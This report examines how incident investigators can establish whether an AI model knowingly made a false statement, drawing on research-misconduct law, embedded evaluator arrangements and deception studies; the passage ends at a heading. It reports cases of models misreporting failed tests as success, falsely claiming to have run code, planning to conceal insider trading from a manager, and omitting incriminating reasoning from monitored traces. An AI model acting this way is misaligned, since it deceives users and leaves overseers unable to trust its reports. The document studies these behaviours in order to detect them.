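Users can save their own conversations, and a business that runs an agent can keep its system prompt and tool logs. Developers hold most of the other records. Some US rules require organisations to preserve or produce AI records. Fischer (2026), in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, explains how federal agencies should decide which inputs, outputs and audit trails are official records. Agencies may destroy official records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Parties to a lawsuit can obtain relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs, according to National Law Review's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026). Neither set of rules entitles the people who run an incident database to a developer's logs.

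A few outside evaluators have recently gained much closer access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

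The redaction right can be broad. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also disagree with Anthropic under these terms. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models under review were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

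OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give assessors some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. For example, METR can sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model earns rewards for good answers) and read the run's transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

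Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that lets the nonprofit's staff read raw reasoning traces from a handful of models, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, for six weeks from early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more, and it can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

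Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a four-month agreement with OpenAI. The terms Mowshowitz quotes allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definitive finding.

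These agreements cover selected models, training runs and risk assessments, so they would not normally produce the log behind a particular user's complaint. But incident databases could copy one practice from them, which is for evaluators to disclose when a redaction affected a conclusion. Readers then know that material is missing, much as ORI does when an institution describes the evidence it set aside. Unlike those readers, ORI can demand the missing material.

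A British parliamentary committee requested such material when it asked for the unredacted version of a METR report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused, saying the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

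## How research offices separate deliberate acts from honest error

Even complete records may not reveal what a researcher knew. A freezer's stored readings can prove that a notebook entry of −80 °C is false, but they cannot show whether the assistant changed the figure on purpose or copied it from the wrong line. US institutions have to decide which happened, because a false record counts as misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

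### The three states of mind

The 2005 version of the HHS rule used those three words without defining them. ORI's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) sets out the definitions that HHS added in 2024:

- To act intentionally is to act "with the aim of carrying out the act".
- To act knowingly is to act "with awareness of the act".
- To act recklessly is to propose, perform or review research, or report its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

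The rule requires that "the misconduct be committed" in one of the three states, so "the act" is best read as the fabrication or falsification itself. "Intentionally" and "knowingly" would make little sense if the act were just writing something down, since even an assistant who copies the wrong line is aware of writing. An assistant who read −60 and wrote −80 acted knowingly if they were aware of recording a false figure, and intentionally if they meant to record one.

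Neither definition includes a wish to deceive. This issue arose in HHS's *Christian Kreipke, Ph.D.* (2018), a ruling on a brain-injury researcher whom ORI had accused of falsification. ORI and Kreipke both proposed definitions of "intentionally" that included misleading the reader. Administrative law judge Sickendick thought this went beyond the rule and adopted a dictionary definition, which HHS later wrote into the regulation in the same words. On his reading, an assistant who writes −80 to keep the log tidy still acts intentionally, even if they expect nobody to use it.

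Recklessness means going ahead despite a known risk. Suppose the head of the laboratory knows that this assistant has invented readings before, and publishes the log without checking it. The head does not know that any particular figure is false, but knows that it might be. ORI says that evidence of recklessness must show the research activity, knowledge of the risk and indifference to it. Showing that the head should have been more careful is not enough, although the line between carelessness and recklessness is disputed.

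An institution may find that someone acted both intentionally and knowingly, but ORI says it cannot combine either finding with recklessness. ORI gives no reason. Based on the definitions, it may be that a person who knows a figure is false is no longer just risking that it is. Criminal law often works differently. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes, proof of knowledge is enough wherever a crime requires recklessness.

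The exclusion makes the most sense when a committee applies it to each false item separately. A researcher might knowingly alter one figure and recklessly publish another. HHS requires a conclusion on each allegation. This may explain why ORI's *Guidance on Admissions* (2025) tells researchers who admit misconduct to state whether they acted "knowingly, intentionally, and/or recklessly", a phrase that otherwise fits poorly with the later guidance.

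### Evidence of a deliberate act

Committees rarely have direct evidence of what someone was thinking, so they infer it. ORI suggests looking at emails from the time, file metadata, successive versions of a manuscript or figure, interviews, and the respondent's written replies. If an early draft labels an image correctly and a later draft labels it falsely, the drafts can show when the label changed and sometimes who changed it.

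In its May 2026 guidance, ORI lists evidence that may support a finding of intentional and knowing conduct, starting with manipulated figures or images. Splicing two photographs together is deliberate, but the person doing it may not realise that it misrepresents the data. A student who trims an image to fit a column, for example, may cut off a band that contradicts the paper's claim. A committee therefore needs to know what the person who edited the image could see and understand.

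ORI also lists falsifications that all support a given hypothesis as evidence of intent. If honest slips help and hurt a hypothesis equally often, the chance that ten independent slips all help it is 1 in 1,024. However, researchers tend to recheck results that disappoint them and accept the ones they hoped for. If a researcher catches nine out of ten unfavourable slips and none of the favourable ones, ten in every eleven remaining slips will be favourable, and the chance that ten remaining slips all help the hypothesis rises to about 39%. One-sided errors can therefore come from one-sided checking, which is a different fault from falsification.

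The next item is motive, and ORI's example is a researcher who acts in response to referees' comments. Nearly every author wants to publish, so ambition alone doesn't show who acted deliberately. Timing makes a motive more informative. If a referee asks for a control experiment that takes two months and the authors return a finished figure after four days, the committee has a specific reason to ask where the data came from.

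The remaining items are a number and pattern of falsifications that could not have arisen without intentional and knowing conduct, a single falsification that could not have arisen without it, and any combination of the evidence. The first two nearly restate the conclusion, because a committee can apply them only after ruling out innocent explanations. ORI does not say how to rule them out. One necessary step is to count separate acts as well as false results, because a mislabelled file that five people copy into ten documents produces ten false figures from one mistake. The same caution applies to an AI model that repeats a falsehood many times after reading it in a single faulty source.

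### Evidence of an honest mistake

In its *Guidance on Honest Error* (September 2025), ORI tells institutions to compare the researcher's practices with those of the field and to check whether the research record supports the claim of error. They should then consider whether an honest mistake is scientifically plausible in the particular experiment. A researcher could easily confuse two adjacent tubes with similar labels, but a mix-up that changed only the three readings that spoiled a trend is harder to explain.

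The committee should also search the respondent's other papers and grant applications to find out whether the problem is part of a pattern, because an allegation usually begins with whatever one reader happened to notice. A lone error in a large body of work is good evidence of a slip only if someone has checked that work. When there are many allegations, ORI suggests asking whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis.

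ORI's last group of indicators concerns the respondent's behaviour. ORI lists examples to consider in context but does not say whether they suggest a deliberate act or an honest error, and each can reasonably be read in at least two ways.

| What the committee sees | Reading that favours honest error | Reading that favours misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent readily admits the mistake but does not try to explain it | The respondent accepts the evidence and cannot remember what happened | The respondent hopes to end the review before the committee finds more |
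| The respondent seems to understand the science poorly | Someone with the same training could easily have made the mistake | The respondent is feigning ignorance, or knew the risk of doing the work without help |
| The respondent took steps to correct the data | The respondent cares whether the record is right | The respondent acted only after someone else had noticed |

More facts can sometimes settle whether an act was deliberate or an honest error. A correction that the researcher sent to the journal before anyone complained is much better evidence of honesty than one sent a week after the institution took the hard drives. A committee can also test a claim of ignorance against the respondent's earlier papers, which may describe the correct method in detail.

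ORI's rules for the contents of a signed admission limit what an outsider can learn from it. ORI says that the statement should not allude to honest error, a difference of opinion, or mitigating factors such as poor training or a broken instrument. Respondents can raise those points in their replies to the institution's reports. An admission that mentions no innocent explanation may therefore only be following the required form. ORI also warns institutions not to let an early admission narrow an investigation, and requires them to explain how they confirmed that the person was culpable and that the admission covers all the misconduct.

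### Who has to prove what

The institution or HHS must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence. The respondent must prove any affirmative defence, meaning a separate ground for avoiding the finding, to the same standard. The officials who drafted the 2005 rule treated honest error as an affirmative defence, as Sickendick explained in the Kreipke ruling.

Evidence of honest error also weakens the institution's case. If the respondent probably made an honest error, the institution cannot have shown that the respondent probably acted knowingly. The drafters took this arrangement from *Martin v. Ohio*, a 1987 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove self-defence. The jury could still use the evidence of self-defence to doubt that the state had proved murder.

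The regulation requires decision-makers to consider credible evidence of honest error "presented by the respondent". ORI's guidance requires institutions to consider such evidence whoever supplies it. If a committee finds an email in which a technician warns that two sample boxes have been swapped, it has to weigh the email even if the respondent never mentions it. An institution doesn't have to disprove honest error when there is no evidence of it.

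Suppose the committee thinks a deliberate change and an honest error are equally likely. The researcher has not proved honest error, but the institution still loses because it had to show that misconduct was more likely than not. A decision that misconduct was not proved can therefore mean either that the researcher made an honest error or that the committee could not tell.

The rule that recklessness excludes the other two states creates a harder case. A committee might see a 40% chance that the respondent knew a figure was false, a 30% chance of recklessness and a 30% chance of honest error. Misconduct is then 70% likely, but neither knowledge nor recklessness passes 50%. The regulation joins the states with "or", which suggests that the committee could find misconduct, but ORI's guidance seems to require it to choose one state and does not address what happens when it cannot. Treating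 recklessness as a minimum, as the Model Penal Code does, would avoid this problem.

### The dispute over honest error in the 2024 rule

When HHS proposed revising the rule in October 2023, ORI (2023) said it wanted to clarify "vague concepts, and undefined terms". The proposal defined honest error. HHS received 171 distinct comments on the whole proposal, from 123 institutions and 46 individuals. Of those who commented on the definition of honest error, a minority asked ORI to mention good faith and intent and to give examples. Most wanted ORI to remove the definition as unnecessary, and ORI did.

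Leaving "honest error" undefined lets committees deal with mistakes that no drafter foresaw, but it also lets institutions apply the term differently. One might reserve it for a mistake by someone who took reasonable care, while another might apply it to anything short of recklessness. The minority's request for examples therefore had merit. ORI's September 2025 guidance only partly meets that request, because it lists what to examine but includes no worked case.

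ORI had also proposed that institutions could find honest error only in a full investigation, not in the earlier inquiry. Sickendick quotes an argument for this limit from the 2005 rule's drafters. They regarded honest error as part of the question of state of mind, which an institution decides only after completing an investigation. An inquiry does not require a full review of the evidence, so an institution that accepts an innocent explanation at that stage may do so before anyone has opened the relevant files.

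Commenters replied that the bar would unfairly burden respondents and institutions. A researcher who could show within a week that two files had swapped names would still have to go through a full investigation. ORI agreed and dropped the bar. The law firm Ropes & Gray counts the bar among several proposals ORI withdrew after serious objections.

An institution can close a case at the inquiry stage because the error was honest, but it cannot find misconduct at that point. This difference seems reasonable, since a mistaken finding of guilt harms the person more than a mistaken closure does. However, institutions may accept an innocent explanation for some false records too early. To limit this risk, the inquiry report must note any potential evidence of honest error, and ORI recommends that institutions record their reasoning in enough detail for the office to review it.

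ORI kept its definitions of "intentionally" and "knowingly" with less difficulty. Several commenters asked how "knowingly" differed from "intentionally" and "recklessly", but ORI left the wording unchanged because extra terms "could introduce ambiguity". ORI had also planned to delete the rule's section on evidentiary standards, reasoning that other parts of the rule covered them. After commenters objected, it restored the section, including the statement of who bears the burden of proof.

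### Thereza Imanishi-Kari: errors without proof of intent

The best-known contested case began with a 1986 paper in the journal *Cell*. Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked on it with David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate. The paper reported that inserting an antibody gene into mice changed the antibodies the animals made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, then found notebook pages that seemed to conflict with the paper.

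Scientists at Tufts University and MIT reviewed concerns about Imanishi-Kari's data and found no misconduct. A scientific panel for the National Institutes of Health found errors that needed correction but no fraud. A congressional subcommittee later asked the US Secret Service to examine her notebooks. In 1994, the Office of Research Integrity concluded that she had deliberately fabricated and falsified data, and officials proposed barring her from federal funding for ten years.

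Thereza Imanishi-Kari appealed the Office of Research Integrity's (ORI) charges to the Departmental Appeals Board, which hears appeals within the Department of Health and Human Services. The board's decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D.* (1996), records a six-week hearing, more than 70 original notebooks and a 6,500-page transcript. The panel of two board members and an independent scientist ruled that ORI had not proved any of its charges by a preponderance of the evidence.

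ORI's case depended on forensic evidence, part of it statistical, that some of the notebook data were not authentic. ORI's experts argued that certain sets of figures lacked the randomness that genuine experiments would produce. The panel found that ORI had not shown that these experiments should produce such randomness, and that the unquestioned data ORI used for comparison were not comparable. Earlier work by the statistician who ran the analyses indicated that the assumption held only under conditions that probably did not apply. A second ORI statistician testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

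The Secret Service examiners had studied inks, paper and printed tapes from a radiation counter to date particular pages. They assumed that Imanishi-Kari had written the notebook in chronological order as she did the experiments. She had organised the data over several months and assembled the notebook much later, so pages out of sequence were to be expected. The examiners accepted that no single test established fabrication but argued that the results converged. The panel answered that tests "each admittedly insignificant on its own" do not necessarily become significant together. Weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent, but these conclusions relied on the same mistaken assumption about how she had made the notebook.

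The *ORI Newsletter* reported that the decision rested largely on the rejection of the Secret Service testimony, but the panel also found that the alleged falsifications made little sense as deliberate acts. Most of the disputed data never appeared in the paper. Many of the questioned pages contained odd or conflicting results that did not help its conclusions, whereas one of ORI's own experts had testified that faked data usually look too good. ORI theorized, for example, that Imanishi-Kari had invented a page of poor results from a chemical reagent to support a story that the reagent had worked badly before it worked well.

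The paper also contained many errors that did not benefit the authors, which made the panel doubt that the errors in their favour were deliberate. Imanishi-Kari had also hired O'Toole to extend the work, asked her to review a draft and given her access to a notebook with much of the problematic data, which someone hiding a fraud would be unlikely to do.

ORI argued that Imanishi-Kari should have been able to explain each anomaly, since she knew what she had done. The panel disagreed, because an innocent person may not remember years later which printer produced a tape or when someone changed its ribbon. ORI's recent guidance lists a respondent's failure to explain an error among the things to consider. The panel's reasoning is a useful check on that guidance, because failure to explain an error is weaker evidence when the event is older.

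The panel accepted that some anomalies might never be fully explained, and that no hearing can "absolutely rule out the possibility of improper action". It also criticised sloppy record-keeping and blamed everyone involved in the paper for careless writing and editing. None of this could sustain the charges, because ORI had alleged only intentional and deliberate acts. When ORI tried during and after the hearing to argue poor scientific practice as well, the panel considered this unfair to someone who had prepared a defence against different charges.

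### Christian Kreipke: recklessness without proof of knowledge

Recklessness was among the charges in the Kreipke case, and it determined the result. Kreipke studied traumatic brain injury at Wayne State University in Detroit. After a former graduate student complained in 2011, the university found misconduct and dismissed Kreipke. In 2016, the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) charged him with using falsely labelled images and graphs 64 times in grant applications, papers, posters and a book, and proposed excluding him from federal funding for ten years.

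Many of the charges concerned images that appeared more than once with different descriptions. In one example, the same arrangement of bright spots, which marked injured brain cells, appeared in a 2011 paper as tissue from an animal treated with the drug clazosentan and in grant applications as tissue treated with an antibody. Sickendick was not an expert in microscopy, but he could see that the spots matched and infer that at least one description was false. Kreipke agreed that the label in the paper was wrong, but said that he had not known this at the time and that the error was honest.

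ORI's "smoking gun" was Kreipke's emails, which showed that he had edited drafts and sent colleagues the false image before publication. Judge Sickendick ruled that the emails proved Kreipke had the image, but not that he knew its label was false. ORI could not show who had created the labels either. Everyone in the laboratory could use its computers, and no one who had seized or copied the hard drives testified about how they had handled them. A senior colleague whose name was on some of the documents had refused to be interviewed, and the university did not take his computer until 17 months after the others. ORI also failed to establish the qualifications of the investigator who had analysed the images, so the judge compared the images himself.

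The finding of recklessness relied mainly on Kreipke's own statements. He said he had trusted his colleagues' work and had not verified the images. He also knew that the laboratory was disorganised and kept poor records, that many people had access to the files, and that one of them was hostile to him. Sickendick concluded that a lead author who knew all this could not just assume the material was reliable. He found 23 instances of reckless misconduct and recommended excluding Kreipke from federal funding for five years.

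Some of Sickendick's reasoning is open to question. Kreipke and a collaborator said that scientists commonly accept each other's images without checking them, and ORI did not rebut this. Sickendick accepted that this might be true locally, but held that no local custom could excuse false reports in federally funded research. That comes close to treating any false report as a significant departure from accepted practice, even though the rule lists such a departure as a separate requirement. He also wrote that honest error was no defence because the images were undoubtedly false, but honest errors also make research records false. His better argument was that Kreipke had never considered whether the images were correct, despite good reasons to do so.

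Another judge had reached a different conclusion about some of the same events. Kreipke also worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which ended his employment after its own misconduct investigation. He claimed this was retaliation for whistleblowing. In 2017, Dorothy Moran, an administrative judge for the board that hears federal employment disputes, ruled in his favour. She found that he had been lax in supervising the laboratory, that the inaccuracies "could have been inadvertent", and that he had moved quickly to correct them.

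The rulings are compatible because the judges answered different questions. The department had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed Kreipke even if he had not been a whistleblower. Moran also required proof that Kreipke had intended to deceive the department for his own gain, and she considered only his work there. Sickendick applied a lower standard and needed only to find that Kreipke had more likely than not been reckless. Moran therefore counted lax supervision against the allegation of deceit, while Sickendick took it as support for a finding of recklessness.

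Kreipke might have a better defence under the 2024 definition. Sickendick asked whether Kreipke had used material without proper care and with indifference to the risk that it was false. ORI would now have to prove that he knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in the particular circumstances. His knowledge of the shared computers and poor records would still count against him, but he could argue that he knew only that the laboratory was disorganised.

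## Testing whether a model knew its statement was false

A misconduct committee can interview the person who wrote a false record and compare the answers with emails and drafts. To do something similar for an AI model, an investigator first needs a definition of "knew" that logs and experiments can test. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) offers one from work on deception detectors. Deception usually implies an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish for a model, so the paper targets knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false.

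### The definition and its kinds of evidence

Under the definition, the model's final reply must assert at least one statement *s* that can be true or false, and the model must believe that *s* is false given the context *C*, written Bel(¬*s* | *C*). The context is everything that precedes the reply, including the system prompt, the user's messages, any tool results and the reasoning trace.

Because the definition depends on belief, a statement can count as a knowing falsehood even if it happens to be true. If a broken test program reports three failures in code that works, an agent that announces success has contradicted the only evidence it had and is right by luck. This case will seldom appear in incident databases, which start from statements that turned out to be false. The definition's exclusion of omissions and misleading truths matters more for these databases. An agent that lists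 the passing tests and never mentions the failures has asserted nothing it believes to be false, unless it presents the list as complete.

Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. For their purposes, any one of these is enough:

- **Contextual evidence:** the context contains clear evidence for the fact, such as a tool result that states it.
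- **Neutral elicitation:** the context contains a pressure that, given the model's training, should push it towards the false answer. When researchers make the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model gives the other answer with high probability. The changed context must not contain a competing incentive.
- **Training:** the model predicts some body of training text so well that it must have absorbed the fact. The developer's original training may have instilled the belief, or researchers may have trained it in on purpose.

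Anyone with a complete transcript can check for contextual evidence, even without knowing which model wrote the reply. Neutral elicitation requires access to the same version of the model. Evidence from training is mostly available only to developers, although an outsider can reasonably assume that a large model has learned a very well-known fact.

### When the right answer was in the log

The software-testing agent that received three failures and reported success is a clear example of contextual evidence. An investigator can find the failures in the tool log, confirm that they arrived before the report and that no later run replaced them, and compare them with what the agent reported. This takes minutes and doesn't require access to the model.

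Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model that has the information as believing it. This is a weakness because, as with Christian Kreipke's emails, possession does not prove knowledge. They can define the two as equivalent because they need consistent labels for a large dataset, but an incident record that accuses a particular model of a knowing falsehood needs stronger evidence that the model knew the statement was false.

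An investigator with access to the model can restore the transcript to just before the false report and ask the model repeatedly how many tests failed. If it correctly answers three in 20 out of 20 replies, it could retrieve the result at that moment. If the replies vary, the false report looks more like carelessness. The investigator can also edit the log to show no failures, or thirty. An agent that reports success in every version is not basing its report on the result, even if it can state the result correctly when asked.

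False claims about actions are harder to judge because the log contains no result that contradicts them. In 2025, Transluce studied a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had no tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run programs, in one exchange saying it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT, and it often defended such claims when challenged. The log contains no commands, so the claims were false. It is less clear whether the model knew this, because the software had removed its earlier reasoning from the input by the time the user asked a follow-up question. A model that has to explain where a number came from, but can no longer see the calculation, may produce a plausible story. The laptop claim is better evidence that the model knew, since a language model's training text gives it ample grounds to represent itself as software that has no laptop.

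### Asking the same question without the pressure

The best-known application of neutral elicitation is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some goal, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent.

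A second language model reads every reply and identifies which version of the proposition the reply asserts. A program then compares the pressured answer with the neutral ones. If they conflict, MASK counts the pressured answer as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, MASK records "no belief" instead of a lie. It records evasive answers separately.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. They list individual lie rates for ten, ranging from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but tended to be less honest under pressure, so the test measures something other than knowledge.

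The error rate of MASK's automated verdict is a concern when judging a single incident. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the verdict agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time, so it was wrong about one time in seven if the hand labels were right. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure and outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched MASK's verdict 83.6% of the time. This shows that the model could recognise its statement as false afterwards, but not that the same information shaped the statement when the model made it.

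Role-play is another source of error, because a model can write a character who lies without lying to the reader. According to a table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six types of prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. This type needs no neutral question, because the facts are already in the context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine an example in which the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a thriller-style scene, with details such as ramrod posture and a racing pulse. MASK would mark this answer as dishonest.

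Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All but the Gemma model rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety or machine-learning researcher. Smith and colleagues note that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion. This is less of a concern in real incidents, where a user whose tests are failing, for example, did not invent the failures to provoke a lie.

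A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. After MASK prompts, by contrast, simply asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always got it to state its real identity. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

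If a user uploads a document with a wrong date in it, a model that repeats the date may be relying on the document. Asking a neutral question in a fresh conversation removes the document as well as any pressure to answer falsely, so a correct answer there would not show that the model knew the date was wrong when it repeated it. The investigator should therefore keep the document and remove only the pressure. In a real incident, the investigator has to guess what the pressure was and may need to test several possibilities.

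### Wrong answers that nobody encouraged

A model's answer in an incident can differ from its neutral answer even without any pressure. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) distinguished wrong answers a model gives because it lacks a fact from those it gives despite having it. They asked three small models from 2024 more than 20,000 questions from each of two trivia collections. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six attempts were correct and as not knowing it if none were. Few questions fell in between.

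On the TriviaQA question set, the models were right every time on about two thirds of the questions and wrong every time on about 30%. On Natural Questions, which is harder, the shares were roughly 31% and 62%. The researchers then took the questions that a model had answered correctly six times and changed the surrounding text by adding instructions to be truthful, a hesitant speaker, a story about a weak student who only needs to pass, or ordinary requests for help. The models now got 4% to 6% of these TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

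To check the classification, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a calculated set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 5% to 7% of those it made because it lacked the knowledge. This difference supports the distinction on average, but most errors of both kinds remained, so steering cannot show which kind an individual error is.

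Six answers are also a small sample. If the answers were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would have a 53% chance of getting all six right, and one that is right 10% of the time would have the same chance of getting all six wrong. The procedure therefore counts some facts as known that the model occasionally gets wrong, and some as missing that it occasionally gets right.

"Dishonest" is the wrong word in an incident record for errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues use it because the output does not match the model's internal knowledge, but an instruction to be truthful gives the model no reason to prefer the Arctic fox, and the error looks more like a slip of the tongue. High confidence does not identify a lie either, since 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. These results explain why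 Hollinsworth and colleagues require an identifiable pressure. Without that condition, any investigator who found that a model usually answers correctly could call an ordinary slip a knowing falsehood.

### Resampling: a hypothetical date

Suppose a museum asks a chatbot to draft a grant application to restore a bridge. The grant is only for structures at least a century old. The draft says the bridge opened in 1923, but it opened in 1932. An investigator has the original prompt and access to the same version of the model. She asks the model 20 times, in neutral wording, when the bridge opened.

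In one version of the story, 19 of 20 runs give 1932 and one gives 1934. The model can evidently supply the right date, although with only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. This does not show that the 1923 in the draft was a knowing falsehood. If the model gives a wrong date in 5% of runs regardless of the prompt, then 500 of every 10,000 people who ask will receive one, and only those 500 will have anything to report, so incident reports will overrepresent rare answers.

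The investigator should therefore also run the original prompt 20 times, then 20 more times with only the age rule deleted. If 1923 appears in 18 runs with the rule and in none without it, the false date depends on the incentive. Smaller differences can still be informative. If 1923 appears in five runs with the rule and none without, the probability that all five would be runs with the rule by chance is about 2.4%. If it appears once with the rule and never without, the investigator can learn almost nothing from the comparison.

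In the other version, the 20 neutral runs produce eleven different years, none more than four times. This would be classed as "no belief" under MASK, and the date in the draft was probably a guess, which some training methods reward. The grant may still have influenced the guess. If the neutral guesses fall on both sides of the cut-off but nearly all the dates given in the application runs fall on the eligible side, the incentive affected which date the model gave, even though the model didn't know the right one.

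| Neutral question, 20 runs | Original prompt, 20 runs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 19 give 1932 | 18 give 1923 | Something in the prompt produces the false date, possibly the incentive |
| 19 give 1932 | 19 give 1932 and one gives 1923 | A rare slip |
| The years scatter | The years scatter | A guess |
| The years scatter | Nearly all are early enough for the grant | A guess that the incentive influenced |
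| 19 give 1923 | 19 give 1923 | A consistent mistake |

In an example from *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a model who developed the first commercial microprocessor, then asks again after professing loyalty to the chipmaker AMD. The paper classifies the model as deceiving if it always answers Intel the first time and always answers AMD the second, as hallucinating if it answers AMD both times, and as guessing if its answers keep changing.

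### What the reasoning trace adds

Reruns show what a model tends to do, whereas a saved reasoning trace comes from the incident itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip. In some runs, when the model later had to report to its manager, its trace contained the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information", followed by a plan for a reply that would not raise suspicion. Smith and colleagues accept that when a trace spells out an intention to deceive, it is usually clear how to label the transcript.

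A trace without such a plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. In one set of experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers put hints about the right answer into test questions. The hints often changed the model's answer, but the trace acknowledged them only 20% to 30% of the time. Other research suggests that training a model against a monitor that reads its traces can teach it to leave out incriminating reasoning. Smith and colleagues also expect that more capable models may be able to deceive without writing down their reasoning, or may reason in a form people cannot read.

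Traces that seem incriminating also need careful reading. An agent might write that three tests failed, then notice the failures came from an old version of the code, and correctly report success. In the portfolio experiment, the prompt gave the model an elaborate role as a trading bot, and Smith and colleagues question whether it treated its manager as someone it could deceive. Investigators often have no trace to read. Ren and colleagues avoided relying on traces partly because some developers censor or withhold them.

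### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. To train one, researchers collect labelled examples, record the activations for each, and fit a formula that separates the groups. The probe can then score a new statement without relying on the model's reports about itself.

Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate errors made despite knowledge from correct answers. A probe trained on one kind of prompt, such as the hesitant speaker, lost less than five percentage points when tested on the others, which suggests that the errors have something in common inside the model. The probes worked best when trained on errors from the model being tested. Different models made very different errors even on questions that both could answer, so a probe built for one model may be unreliable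 for another.

A probe's accuracy is limited by the labels it is trained on, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A probe trained on role-play or errors may learn to detect fiction or error rather than deception. For example, Simhi and colleagues' probes pick up slips that nobody has reason to call deceptive, so a positive result would not show that a model knowingly made a false statement.

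A probe's flags are also less reliable when knowing falsehoods are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of knowing falsehoods and wrongly flags 3% of other statements. If one statement in a hundred is a knowing falsehood, only about a quarter of the flagged statements will be knowing falsehoods. The probe's score is more informative when an investigator has already confirmed that a statement is false, provided that the probe's test data included honest mistakes. Either use requires access to the model's internals, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

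### Whether the falsehood served a purpose

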